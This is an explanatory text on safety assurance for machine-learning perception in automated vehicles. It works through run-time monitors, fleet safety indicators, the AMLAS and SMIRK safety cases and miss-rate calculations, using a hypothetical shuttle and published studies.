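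Varied training data can improve a model, so the review may find fewer problems. But even if a model was trained on data from twenty cities, engineers still have to measure its miss rate in the twenty-first. Varied test data would reduce the work more directly. If the shuttle's team has measured its detector in rain, in snow and at night, it can reweight those results for many cities and make new recordings only of conditions it hasn't tested.

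### Before a driverless service enters a new city

Waymo has published more about this review than most operators. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists three changes that lead to a new readiness analysis: safety-relevant software updates, new areas of operation and new vehicle platforms. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how Waymo enters a new city. The company compares the system's local performance with a proven baseline, identifies local peculiarities, refines the software where necessary and validates it through driving and simulation.

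*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) describes the decision in more detail. The twelve criteria include predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Reviewers judge a particular combination of vehicle, software, operational design domain, location and fleet size. Staff responsible for each method write a report, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation.

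The board also decides how to deploy the software, and can exclude denser fog from the domain, release to part of the fleet first, or limit the mileage in each city. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where vehicles may drive in the same range of rainfall but different amounts of rain fall, so the remaining risk differs. The reweighting calculation uses the same reasoning, although they give no figures. A mileage limit reduces how many people a wrong prediction can harm but does not make any single encounter safer.

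Public sources describe the stages of Waymo's rollout. Fast Company (2025) reports that in most of five new cities, Waymo first drove with a supervisor in the car and then planned driverless trips with employees before offering rides to the public. Quartz (2026) reports that service in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver also started with employees. On 4 August 2026, Waymo opened its service in Dallas, one of the earlier five cities, to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026).

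California also publishes some of Waymo's applications. In one, Waymo asks the state's Public Utilities Commission for permission to carry paying passengers in a new vehicle, the Ojai. Outsiders can learn from this that the vehicle is about to change, and ask whether crash rates from the older Jaguar still apply.

Most of the evidence behind each approval is not public. Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out targets and benchmarks, which they say industry and regulators still have to agree on. Outsiders can therefore check whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether the system met them in Dallas. They also can't check Waymo's statement in *Safe, Routine, Ready* that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", because Waymo gives no numbers for it. San Antonio was one of the five cities in that announcement. Five months later, a Waymo car there drove into a flooded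 road, which led to the April 2026 recall.

After deployment, outsiders can examine crash reports and the crash comparison that Waymo publishes with its data and method. But a comparison of pedestrian crashes requires about 36 million miles of driving, which will take a long time to accumulate in one new city. An assessor with access to the company's files could learn more on the first day by asking for the list of ways local conditions differ from the data, the number of test encounters in each condition, and the miss rate the company predicted for that city.

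## Monitor the system while it drives

Long winter nights raise the hypothetical shuttle's expected miss rate to 0.19%, almost twice its target. The developers could add a run-time monitor instead of restricting evening service. Such a monitor checks inputs, outputs or assumptions during driving and triggers a safe response when a check fails.

### What a monitor can check

Monitors differ in what they check:

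- Operating limits. The monitor compares speed, position and weather with the operational design domain, for example with the 150 m visibility limit. Engineers can verify such rules, but the rules cover only the limits that somebody wrote down.
- Familiarity of the input. The monitor measures how much an image differs from the training images, whatever the reason for the difference.
- Reliability of the output. The monitor looks for signs of an error, such as low confidence, a box that disappears for one frame, or a lidar object where the camera detector reports nothing. If a driving model also states its reasoning in words, a monitor can compare the statement with the planned path.
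- Safety of the planned motion. The monitor calculates whether the vehicle can still stop or steer clear of everything its sensors have measured.

Checking confidence scores does little to catch missed pedestrians, because a detector that reports no box gives no score to check. Engineers can instead train several copies of a network and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but the copies can also disagree when there are several good answers. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a goal on a 100-square grid. At the end of a row of obstacles, the agents disagreed about whether to go up or down, although both routes were equally good.

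Eilers and colleagues addressed this by subtracting the disagreement that remained when they replaced an unknown obstacle with a familiar one. This reduced the average probability of an undetected hazard from 0.39% to 0.25%, with about the same share of false alarms, roughly 11%. Without any monitor, the probability was 4.2%. To use this method on a street, the shuttle would already have to have identified the unfamiliar object. The researchers also leave open how to find a suitable familiar scene for comparison.

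A check on planned motion can work without identifying objects. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions proposals to define a safe distance from other road users with formal mathematical models. For the shuttle, the simplest version would brake whenever lidar measured something in its path within the 18 m stopping distance. In the Tempe crash, such a check would not have depended on how the software classified the woman. However, she entered the vehicle's lane too late for it to stop, so a check limited to the lane could only have made the collision less severe. To prevent the collision, the monitor would also have had to account for her sideways movement.

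### A detector of unfamiliar images, step by step

One common method compares each new image with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use a version of it as a baseline for their own monitor. With invented thresholds and responses, it could work on the shuttle as follows:

1. The pedestrian detector processes a frame. One of its inner layers produces a grid of 80 by 80 positions with 256 numbers at each.
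2. The monitor averages over the grid, which leaves 256 numbers for the whole image, and scales this list to length 1.
3. It calculates the distance from this list to the stored list for each training image. If c is the cosine of the angle between two lists, their distance is √(2 − 2c).
4. The score is the distance to the fifth-nearest training image. If the monitor used only the nearest, one odd training image could make a strange frame appear familiar.
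5. The engineers have run the monitor on familiar recordings that it did not store, and set the threshold at 0.40, which 1% of those frames exceed.
6. If the score is above the threshold, the shuttle slows to 20 km/h, at which it can stop in about 6 m. If the alarm continues, it pulls over at the next safe place.

On an ordinary morning, c for the fifth neighbour might be 0.95, which gives a score of 0.32 and no alarm. In fog, c might fall to 0.85, which raises the score to 0.55 and triggers an alarm.

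Because the second step takes an average, the method is suited to changes that affect the whole image. A child 48 pixels high and 20 pixels wide covers less than 0.1% of a 1,280 by 960 pixel image, so the average may hardly change even if she is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A detector can find everyone on a street under lighting it never encountered in training, such as pink festival lights, and still miss a woman in an ordinary coat on an ordinary afternoon.

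Suppose 1,000 of the shuttle's 100,000 winter encounters look unfamiliar, and the detector misses the person in 20 of them (2%). In the other 99,000, it misses 168 (0.17%). The detector is about 12 times as likely to miss someone in an unfamiliar encounter, yet a monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar images would catch only 20 of the 188 misses. It would also raise 980 alarms about people the detector had found.

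Researchers have long studied misclassification and unfamiliar inputs together. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks, 2016) calls the two problems related and shows that a classifier's highest probability tends to be lower for both. A low score can therefore help detect either problem, but it doesn't show which one occurred. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular methods measure uncertainty, or distance from the training data, rather than unfamiliarity. For example, a person half hidden by a van can make a detector uncertain even if the training data contain thousands of partly hidden people.

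The shuttle's monitor mainly needs to catch cases where the detector has missed a person. Engineers should judge it by how well it does this, even if its designers built it to recognise unfamiliar images.

### Sixty per cent of misses, 360 false alarms an hour

If a monitor catches 60% of the shuttle's winter misses in time for it to stop, the remaining miss rate is 0.4 × 0.19%, or 0.076%, which is below the 0.1% target. But the engineers' more cautious estimate of the winter miss rate was 0.34%, which would leave 0.136%. The monitor would then have to catch 71% of misses to meet the target.

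The 60% catch rate is hard to establish because the team can measure it only on encounters that the detector missed, and the test set contained 17 of these. If the monitor catches ten of them, or 59%, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its catch rate is about 36%. At that rate, the winter estimate would fall only to 0.12%.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. If a monitor checks ten frames a second and 1% of ordinary frames trigger a false alarm, there will be 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The shuttle would hardly ever reach normal speed, and if it braked hard each time, standing passengers could fall.

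Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring the monitor to flag several frames in a row. Consecutive frames are not independent, so this helps less than it would if they were. If false alarms in different frames were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours of driving. Suppose instead that each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms an hour then form about 180 runs with an average length of two frames. A quarter of those runs reach three frames, which leaves 45 false alarms an hour. Getting below one an hour would require nine frames in a row.

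The ninth frame arrives 0.8 seconds after the first. In that time, the shuttle travels 8.9 m at top speed, which is more than the 7 m the engineers allowed for the tracker's delay and errors in measured distance. To wait for nine frames and stay within that allowance, the shuttle could drive no faster than about 30 km/h.

The filter can also suppress real alarms. If the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging each frame of a dangerous approach, independently of the others, it flags all of the first nine only 39% of the time. A rule that requires six frames out of nine would raise an alarm in 99% of these approaches, but it would also let through more false alarms. The engineers therefore have to measure the 60% with the filter on and count only alarms that leave enough distance to stop.

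### How much recent monitors catch

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a normal approach. The second checks four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It fits a distribution to each property in the training images and rejects an image if any property is extreme. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training.

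The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives rejected images as a percentage of all test images, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
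| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The check on internal values did the most to separate wrong results from correct ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

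Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor directly on the failure that matters for pedestrian detection, missing a person. They ran the object detector YOLOv8 on photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and labelled each photograph by whether the detector had missed anyone. Their monitor turns YOLOv8's internal values into a list of 64 numbers and does the same for DINO, a general image network. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when YOLOv8 finds everyone and in different directions when it misses someone.

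They tested the monitor on 2,693 other photographs, with its threshold set to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had missed nobody. YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of people in all the photographs and 15.5% in those the monitor accepted, a reduction of 57%. The nearest-neighbour method described above lowered the share missed only to 34.9%, as one would expect if most misses happen in familiar images.

When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the comparison of directions with an ordinary small network, the result was still 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on labelled failures and combining the two networks. The evidence also covers only single photographs. At ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour before filtering. Zimmermann and colleagues note that running both networks adds significant computing time and leave the delay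 for future work.

### Anomalies that nobody tested

A monitor can catch every error under one kind of anomaly and miss most errors under another, so testing it on only one kind can overstate how well it works. Dario and colleagues also degraded their runway images in five ways, at three levels of severity. With medium Gaussian noise, the check on image properties rejected every image, so it caught all the network's errors. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same check caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

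Noise probably changes the four image properties much more than this kind of blur does. When engineers choose the properties, they decide in advance which changes the monitor can detect. Li and colleagues find that showing a monitor examples of anomalies during training, known as outlier exposure, doesn't correct the mismatch between what these methods measure and what engineers want to know.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on six new kinds of image without changing its threshold. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, YOLOv8 found 66.1% of people without the monitor and 71.4% in the images the monitor accepted, so the share missed fell by only 16%. Across all six kinds, which included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average share found rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In their conclusion, they claim about 85% on new kinds of image too, but their table contradicts this.

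Weather matters much more to a shuttle than cartoons do. If the shuttle's monitor caught only 16% of misses in bad weather instead of 60%, it would reduce a miss rate of 0.19% to just 0.16%.

As with the invariance tests, the shuttle's team can hold back whole types of anomaly for testing. It could choose the monitor's settings using recordings of fog and glare, then measure the catch rate on rain, a scratched lens and people in costumes. Even then, an average catch rate over five types doesn't guarantee the same rate on a sixth.

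### An emergency stop in a car park

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) connected two monitors to a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3. The first monitor compares the objects reported by separate camera and lidar networks. To avoid alarms about distant objects, it checks only a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The second looks for unfamiliar objects and behaviour in the camera image.

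In this design, if most of the perception networks agree, the car can ignore one that disagrees. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car can switch to simpler software that groups lidar points and recognises objects by their size and shape. It can also stop, or call a human operator in a remote control centre.

Aslam and colleagues tested two scenes in a car park. In one, they fixed a poster of a car to a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the car could detect the disagreement but not settle it by majority vote.

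In the other scene, a person lay in the car's path. The second monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and recorded the data. After the team retrained the network on that recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The car then relied on its normal planner to brake.

These trials show that the monitors can trigger a stop in a real vehicle, but Aslam and colleagues describe the trials as a qualitative assessment and give no catch rate or false-alarm rate. They tested each monitor separately and did not validate the automatic switch to the simpler software. Recognising the same kind of scene after retraining is also little evidence that the system would recognise other people lying on other streets.

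### Indicators across a fleet

A monitor in one vehicle has to react within a second or so. Developers can also combine data from a whole fleet over weeks to check whether the claims in the safety argument are still true. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that an indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim.

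Lagging indicators count harm and other events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected emergency stops, are meant to give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The shuttle's team could use these invented indicators:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
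| The detector misses at most 0.1% of encounters | More than 5 misses in a monthly random sample of 5,000 encounters | The claim may be false, or the month unlucky |
| The brakes achieve at least 5 m/s² | A lower deceleration in any emergency stop | The assumption is false for that road surface |
| Lidar and radar miss at most 1% of the people the camera misses | A higher share in the reviewed recordings | The sensors may fail together more often than assumed |
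| Nobody lies in the road | One confirmed case | The assumption is false |

According to Ratiu and colleagues, a violated indicator means that its claim is violated. This rule works for the brakes, where one reliable measurement below 5 m/s² disproves the assumption, but it is too strong for a miss rate. If the detector's true rate is exactly 0.1%, the team will find more than five misses in 38% of months. Raising the alarm only at ten or more misses reduces such false alarms to 3% of months, but if the true rate rises to 0.15%, the alarm will sound in only 22% of months.

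Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace this yes-or-no verdict with a graded one. For r frames that satisfy an indicator and s that violate it, they calculate

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With three violations among the ten, belief is 0.58 and disbelief 0.25. The method combines each window of ten frames with the earlier evidence for the claim, then applies an extra penalty for violations. In a simulated construction zone where traffic cones probably hid one another from the detector, belief in the claim fell immediately and recovered slowly. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators act only when a drop persists, to avoid constantly changing course.

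The penalty deliberately departs from the usual rules of probability, so the result isn't the probability that the claim is true. The method also treats two different counts as the same kind of evidence. The original evidence is a count of individual cones (2,334 found and 106 missed), while the indicator is a count of frames in which the detector missed at least half the cones. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, information the shuttle's team would not have on a street.

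Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim may still be false when no indicator is violated. They therefore propose a second set of indicators to monitor the first set and how staff respond to it. If a crash occurs without an earlier violation of a leading indicator, the first set is inadequate. If an indicator is violated again before staff have analysed the previous violation, staff are falling behind. If violations continue after a remedy, the remedy has failed, as when Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the June software update. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested these proposals on a fleet.

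### From an alarm to the hazard list

Suppose the shuttle stops one night because lidar measures an obstacle that the camera detector does not report. The shuttle saves the raw sensor data from the 20 seconds around the stop. The next morning, an engineer reviews the recording and sees that the obstacle was a man lying in the road after a fall.

The recording disproves the written assumption that nobody lies in the road. The engineers add the case to the hazard list and review the requirement that the detector find anyone at least 48 pixels high at 25 m. A man lying down may be only 40 cm high, or 19 pixels at that distance, so the requirement never covered him. They write a new requirement, record volunteers lying on several surfaces, and use some of the recordings to retrain the detector and the rest to test it.

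This may take months, so the developers must also decide how the shuttle drives in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from reducing speed or shrinking the operating area to grounding the whole fleet. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), field evidence is the main source for improving a safety argument after deployment, but the argument must be valid at all times. The developers therefore cannot keep relying on a disproved assumption while they work on the new detector.

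Regulators also want this information. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes in-service monitoring and reporting as part of an assessment method from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Used on a large scale, such monitoring and reporting would extend safety assessment over a system's lifetime.

### Protection now and discovery later

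The shuttle's safety argument could include the claim that the monitor catches at least 60% of the detector's misses in time for the shuttle to stop. It could also include the claim that the monitor will reveal false assumptions to the developers. These claims require different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

An emergency brake that relies on lidar may prevent a collision when the camera misses someone, but nobody learns that the camera failed unless the shuttle records the mismatch between lidar and camera. An alarm half a second before impact comes too late to prevent the collision but can still trigger a useful recording.

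A monitor also needs a much lower catch rate to discover unlisted conditions than to protect people from them. Suppose an unlisted condition makes the detector miss someone once in 10,000 encounters, and the monitor flags only 20% of these misses. The monitor offers the people involved little protection, but by the rule of three, the developers have a 95% chance of recording at least one miss after 15 have occurred, or about 150,000 encounters.

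Staff must still recognise what the recording shows. If one shuttle produces 360 false alarms an hour for ten hours a day, and each takes ten seconds to review, reviewing them all takes another ten hours. Staff who skip most of the recordings may overlook the important one. They also need to review a random sample of encounters without alarms, because the monitor may miss the same things as the detector.

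Over those 150,000 encounters, the detector misses 15 people in the unlisted condition, and the monitor fails to flag about 12 of them. If the other sensors miss them too, discovering the problem later does not protect these people, so the developers cannot use later discovery to justify accepting a known hazard today.

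## Combine the evidence and look for its weak points

The developers of the invented shuttle now have a hazard list, a set of exclusions, a test report and the results of trials with a monitor. Even if an assessor finds each document sound, that doesn't establish that the shuttle is safe for pedestrians. The developers still have to explain how each result supports the claim above it in the safety argument, and find out which results would fail together.

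### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case while developing the component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Each of the six AMLAS stages ends with a piece of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for engineers to fill in.

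1. Scoping. The engineers describe the component's role and surroundings, and set safety requirements that don't mention machine learning. The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 m of their true position.
2. Requirements. The engineers translate these demands into measures that suit a network. Here they ask for a mean average precision of at least 0.90, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
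3. Data. The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it has too few real ones.
4. Learning. The developers train many candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices, and use the internal test data to select a compromise between missed signs and false ones.
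5. Verification. The team tests the chosen network on data that played no part in development, and deliberately includes hard cases such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the network on the vehicle's computer, repeat the tests there and plan how to monitor it. The repetition matters because the on-board software may store the network's weights less precisely.

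The translation in stage 2 can go wrong even in this small example. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the requirement on the network but not the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to validate the translation through expert review or simulation, and a careful reviewer would reject this average precision threshold.

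The ranges in stage 2 also determine how much data the team needs. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three features have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data requirements call for samples of every viable combination. Hard cases may be more common in the verification set than on the road. If they are, the overall failure rate in that set can't be used as an estimate of the rate in operation, and engineers have to reweight the results by condition, as the shuttle's team did for day and night.

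Engineers may have to return to stage 1 after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged during the use of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, which led to a new review of the hazard analysis.

AMLAS assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. It also leaves open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements. A team can therefore produce every document AMLAS requires and still have to argue that the contents are good enough.

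### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

Most companies keep their safety cases private. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK uses the object detector YOLO and a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers, and they released the software and the safety case under an open-source licence.

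Borg and colleagues chose a minimal operational design domain, but their safety case was still large. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, from requirements to test logs. They claim that their evidence is sufficient for the learned component in this domain. The domain is simulated, so a team that wanted to put the same detector on a street would need new evidence.

One of their lessons is that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of negative examples, which are images without a pedestrian. This is plausible because a simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled. A real street may have a shop mannequin or a life-size advertisement that makes the vehicle brake when no pedestrian is there.

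Borg and colleagues also found that the formula for choosing between candidate networks includes a decision about safety, because it sets how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Suppose the shuttle's team has one network with 10 misses and 500 false alarms, and another with 12 misses and 200 false alarms. Each false alarm adds one penalty point, and the network with the lower total wins. If a miss counts as 100 false alarms, the second network wins with 1,400 points against 1,500. If a miss counts as 200, the first wins with 2,500 against 2,600. Borg and colleagues want the whole team to agree on this weight, rather than leave it to one programmer.

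### From missed frames to crashes

A test report gives misses per frame or per encounter, whereas the top of a safety case concerns crashes. The safety case by Salay and colleagues connects the two with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario in which a certain behaviour would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would produce this behaviour. The rate for one pattern is a product of three factors:

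pattern rate = (how often the scenario occurs) × (chance of such an error sequence in it) × (chance that the sequence ends in a crash)

The engineers add up the patterns and include the residual for everything unlisted.

The worked example covers one pattern, a stopped car ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h, and its lidar detector processes ten frames a second.

1. At top speed, the vehicle can no longer avoid the stopped car if it interrupts its braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker remembers a car through nine missed frames, so the detector must miss at least 14 frames of the approach.
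2. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
3. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is 0.00115% in ordinary scenes and 0.206% in crowded ones.
4. At most 97.3% of scenes are ordinary and at most 4.3% are crowded, so the weighted sum is about 0.01%.
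5. The vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 m and travels 1.11 m per frame, so the scenario ends in 0.22% of frames. If every such error sequence causes a crash, the rate is at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, plus a residual that Salay and colleagues leave unspecified.

At ten frames a second, this bound allows one crash every 126 hours, or about every 5,000 km. The true rate may be much lower, since several of the inputs are pessimistic, but the bound is far too high to support a claim that the vehicle is safe.

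The calculation does show the engineers where to collect more data. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes, but these scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the bound because the sample is small, with only three misses in 67 frames. Salay and colleagues' approximation for the confidence limit is also poor for so few misses. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% instead of 11%, which raises the whole bound roughly sixteenfold.

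The assumption that errors are independent between frames is even less plausible. Salay and colleagues concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If it misses one in a thousand stopped cars in every frame, the chance of a dangerous error sequence is at least 0.1%, ten times the calculated value. Counting whole encounters, as the shuttle's team does, avoids this problem but requires many more recordings.

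### The same safety case with a fuzzy monitor

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) apply this safety case to YOLOv5, a camera detector, with images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They want a monitor whose reasons people can read. Its rules are "fuzzy", meaning an image can belong to a group of conditions to some degree, such as 70% to "overcast day in a city".

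The monitor learned ten groups from the weather, the type of street, the time of day and image properties such as brightness and contrast. The detector was unreliable in two of them, one on clear nights and one on overcast days, both on city streets. Salvi and colleagues exclude these two groups from the operational design domain. An engineer can read and discuss the exclusion, but it gives a single value for each image property, such as a brightness of 18.167, so someone still has to decide how close to that value an image must be before the exclusion applies.

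For the remaining eight groups, they calculate a misperception rate of 0.23. They multiply this by 0.0022 for the frequency of stopped cars and by 1 for the chance of a crash to get a hazardous rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which, taken literally, means a crash about every three minutes.

The calculation counts one missed frame as enough to cause a crash, although Salvi and colleagues state that it takes 14. Correcting this wouldn't fix the result, because with a miss rate of 23% and misses independent between frames, the detector would miss at least 14 of 55 frames in about 40% of approaches.

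In their test of the monitor, only about 0.5% of the validation images contained a hazardous miss, compared with the 23% in the safety case. Allowances for sampling error in small groups may explain part of the gap, but an assessor should ask what explains the rest before using either figure.

The fuzzy monitor caught none of these hazardous misses and left more hazard than any of the four alternatives, including one that raised alarms at random. It did raise false alarms on only 3% of images, whereas a neural network that caught about 85% of the hazardous misses raised them on 77%. The abstract's claim that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors therefore doesn't hold for hazardous misses. The test contained only about a dozen such misses, so even a monitor that usually catches a fifth of them could have caught none by chance.

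### Add up the shuttle's evidence

The invented shuttle's evidence is easier to add up because its target is already stated in terms of encounters. If the monitor catches 60% of the detector's misses, the winter miss rate is 0.076%, and unrecognised fog adds 0.0025%. The total is about 0.078%, below the target of 0.1%.

The total changes considerably with less favourable assumptions:

| Assumptions | Misses before monitoring | Fog leak | Total |
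|---|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rates, monitor catches 60% | 0.19% | 0.0025% | 0.078% |
| Upper bounds for day (0.087%) and night (0.72%), monitor catches 60% | 0.34% | 0.0025% | 0.14% |
| Measured miss rates, monitor catches 36% | 0.19% | 0.0025% | 0.12% |
| Measured miss rates, monitor catches 60%, detector misses everyone in unrecognised fog | 0.19% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Upper bounds for day and night, monitor catches 36% | 0.34% | 0.0025% | 0.22% |

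The developers therefore can't yet claim that the shuttle meets its target in winter. The second row is somewhat pessimistic, because the day and night results would both have to be unlucky for the two upper bounds to apply at once. But the night bound alone accounts for most of the total.

More night recordings would help most. If the measured night rate stays at 0.4%, the team needs about 21,000 night encounters, ten times as many as now, to bring the second row down to 0.1%. If encounters on the same drive are as closely related as the team assumed when it tested the detector, the team needs about twice that number.

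The same recordings would help the team evaluate the monitor, because 21,000 night encounters should contain about 85 misses. If the monitor caught 51 of them, the lower bound on its catch rate would rise from 36% to about 50%. The total with all the cautious values would still be about 0.12%. Until the team has better evidence, it can restrict evening service.

The favourable total also assumes that the monitor catches the same share of misses by day and by night, and that the recorded nights resemble winter nights. The fog estimate assumes that the detector misses people no more often in unrecognised fog than in other fog. The claim has also changed, because the original target applied to the camera detector, whereas the total describes the detector and monitor together.

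This creates a risk of counting the lidar twice. In a million winter encounters, the detector misses 1,900 people. Suppose lidar and radar fail to detect 1% of them, or 19 people. If the monitor looks for lidar objects that the camera didn't report, it can catch 1,140 of the 1,900 but none of the 19, so all 19 are among the remaining 760. An engineer who assumes that lidar and radar also miss only 1% of the 760 would expect about eight undetected people, fewer than half the actual number.

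### Argue for the confidence as well

A safety argument explains why a claim should be true, and a separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust a particular step in the safety argument. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues marked six such steps in the safety case for a learned component. At two of them, engineers must show that the test data are good enough and that the test results support the claim about performance.

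For the shuttle, the developers would have to defend four statements about their night test:

- The recordings could reveal the faults that matter, such as failing on people in wet dark clothing.
- The recordings represent the nights on which the shuttle will drive.
- A low miss rate in the test goes together with a low miss rate on the street.
- The result extends to situations that nobody has recorded or thought of.

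An experiment by Burton and colleagues shows how a good test score can hide a weakness. They trained a small network, SqueezeNet, on street photographs and looked for parts that respond to the lower half of a person's body. They then covered the lower half of every detected person in 383 images from Munich. The ten parts they list were active in 80% to 85% of the original images but in only 5% to 25% of the covered ones.

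This shows that the network had learned features specific to legs, which a count of misses among partly hidden people would not have revealed. Engineers can use the finding to add test images in which prams or street furniture hide the legs. The experiment doesn't measure how many more people the network missed. In one example image, the network still found a woman whose legs were covered.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the analysis from the Fraunhofer Institute, distinguishes four levels of uncertainty. Events on the street vary by chance, a limited sample leaves statistical error, the evidence may be incomplete or irrelevant, and the engineers may misunderstand how the outcomes arise. Recording more night encounters reduces only the statistical error. If the shuttle's team doesn't realise that wet asphalt matters, it won't know that it has recorded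 the wrong evenings.

### Look for reasons the argument is wrong

Engineers who have spent two years on a system tend to look for evidence that it works. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, counters this by including defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, in the safety case. The developers write down each defeater beside the claim it applies to. They must then refute the defeater, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

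Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe five kinds of reasoning step in Assurance 2.0. Side claims state what must also be true for a step to work. In the shuttle's safety case, the steps could look like this:

- Concretion makes a claim more specific. "Safe for pedestrians" becomes "misses at most 0.1% of encounters". The side claim is that lidar and radar detect nearly everyone the camera misses.
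- Substitution replaces one claim with another. The miss rate on recordings takes the place of the miss rate on the street, provided that the recordings resemble the street.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, here day, night and fog. The parts must cover all the shuttle's driving.
- Calculation combines numbers, as in the table above, and the formula must fit the way the failures occur.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a document. The test report must describe the same network that the shuttle carries.

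Writing out the side claims makes defeaters easier to find. One defeater, "The night recordings all come from dry summer evenings", is an objection to the substitution. The team can refute it by producing recordings of wet winter evenings, or accept it and limit the claim to dry evenings. Another defeater, "The monitor uses the same lidar as the back-up", is an objection to the calculation, and more test drives would not resolve it.

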